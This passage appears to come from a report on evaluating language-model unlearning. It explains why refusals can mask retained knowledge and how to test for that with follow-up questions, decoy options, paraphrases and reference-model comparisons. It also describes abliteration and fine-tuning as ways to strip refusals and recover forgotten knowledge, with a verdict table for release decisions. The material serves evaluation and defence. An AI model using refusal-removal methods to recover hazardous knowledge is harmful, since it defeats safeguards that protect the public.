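Conversational tests are even easier to misread, because they count a refusal as a failure to answer. The model that Chen and colleagues steered towards "I don't know" did well on surface measures of forgetting, but still picked the right answer 45.83% of the time when it could not refuse. *DUET* (2026), which presents a method for training a model to refuse, concedes that it is hard to tell whether such a model has forgotten or is only declining to answer.

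Gu and colleagues suggest two easy checks. The first is to ask a mild follow-up question when a model responds "I don't know". If it then answers, it had retained the knowledge. The second adds "I don't know" as a fifth option to each multiple-choice question, then replaces that option's text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. A model that was choosing the option to report ignorance should then stop choosing it. Some models unlearned by gradient ascent chose "I don't know" very often, but the rate fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options, because these models had been favoring a position rather than the meaning of the words.

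It also helps to ask about each fact in many wordings, as Singh and colleagues did, because testing with a single wording can substantially overestimate forgetting. Written answers work best if the developer counts a fact as remembered when any reply is right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, independent random guesses will include at least one right answer in ten attempts about 94% of the time, so the developer would have to give a model without the knowledge the same number of attempts for comparison.

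Comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the forget set avoids some of these problems. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) does this by generating text from each model and measuring how much probability the other assigns to it. On TOFU and a similar test for image generators, methods with nearly perfect conventional scores failed to produce models that matched the reference, and many left the model further from it than before unlearning. But a large difference doesn't always mean that knowledge remains. A model that was never trained on text about Varnholt would probably guess a birthplace, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would differ from it even if no knowledge of Varnholt remained.

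### Exposed, not exposed or untested

When developers report whether unlearning held up, they should name the unlearning method, the model and the kind of edit they tested, since the same copy of a model can resist abliteration but regain the removed knowledge after fine-tuning.

| Verdict | What the results have to show |
|---|---|
| Exposed to abliteration | Refusals fell on held-out prompts. Forget-set scores rose more than in the controls, in written answers as well as multiple choice. General ability did not rise with them. |
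| Not exposed to abliteration | Refusals fell to a low level and the model still writes sensible answers. The confidence interval excludes any gain large enough to matter. The same test does bring back knowledge in a model known to hide it behind refusals. |
| Untested | The model had no refusals to remove, the edit failed, the model broke, or the measures disagree. |

When a developer tests with fine-tuning, a fall in refusals matters only if the fine-tuning was meant to uncensor the model. The developer instead has to show that a model without the knowledge doesn't gain as much from the same fine-tuning.

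The developer should decide in advance how large a gain in score would matter. The ILU-RMU result comes close to "not exposed", because the edit removed the refusals and the interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 points. However, the test lacked a model whose refusals were known to conceal knowledge. Removing the unlearning direction partly substitutes for that comparison, because it raised the same copy's score by more than 23 points, which showed that the score could rise.

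A "not exposed" result covers only the edits the developer tried. Someone may later remove several directions at once or use a technique not yet invented, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. For a dangerous forget set, it would be prudent to treat "untested" as "exposed" when deciding whether to release the weights.
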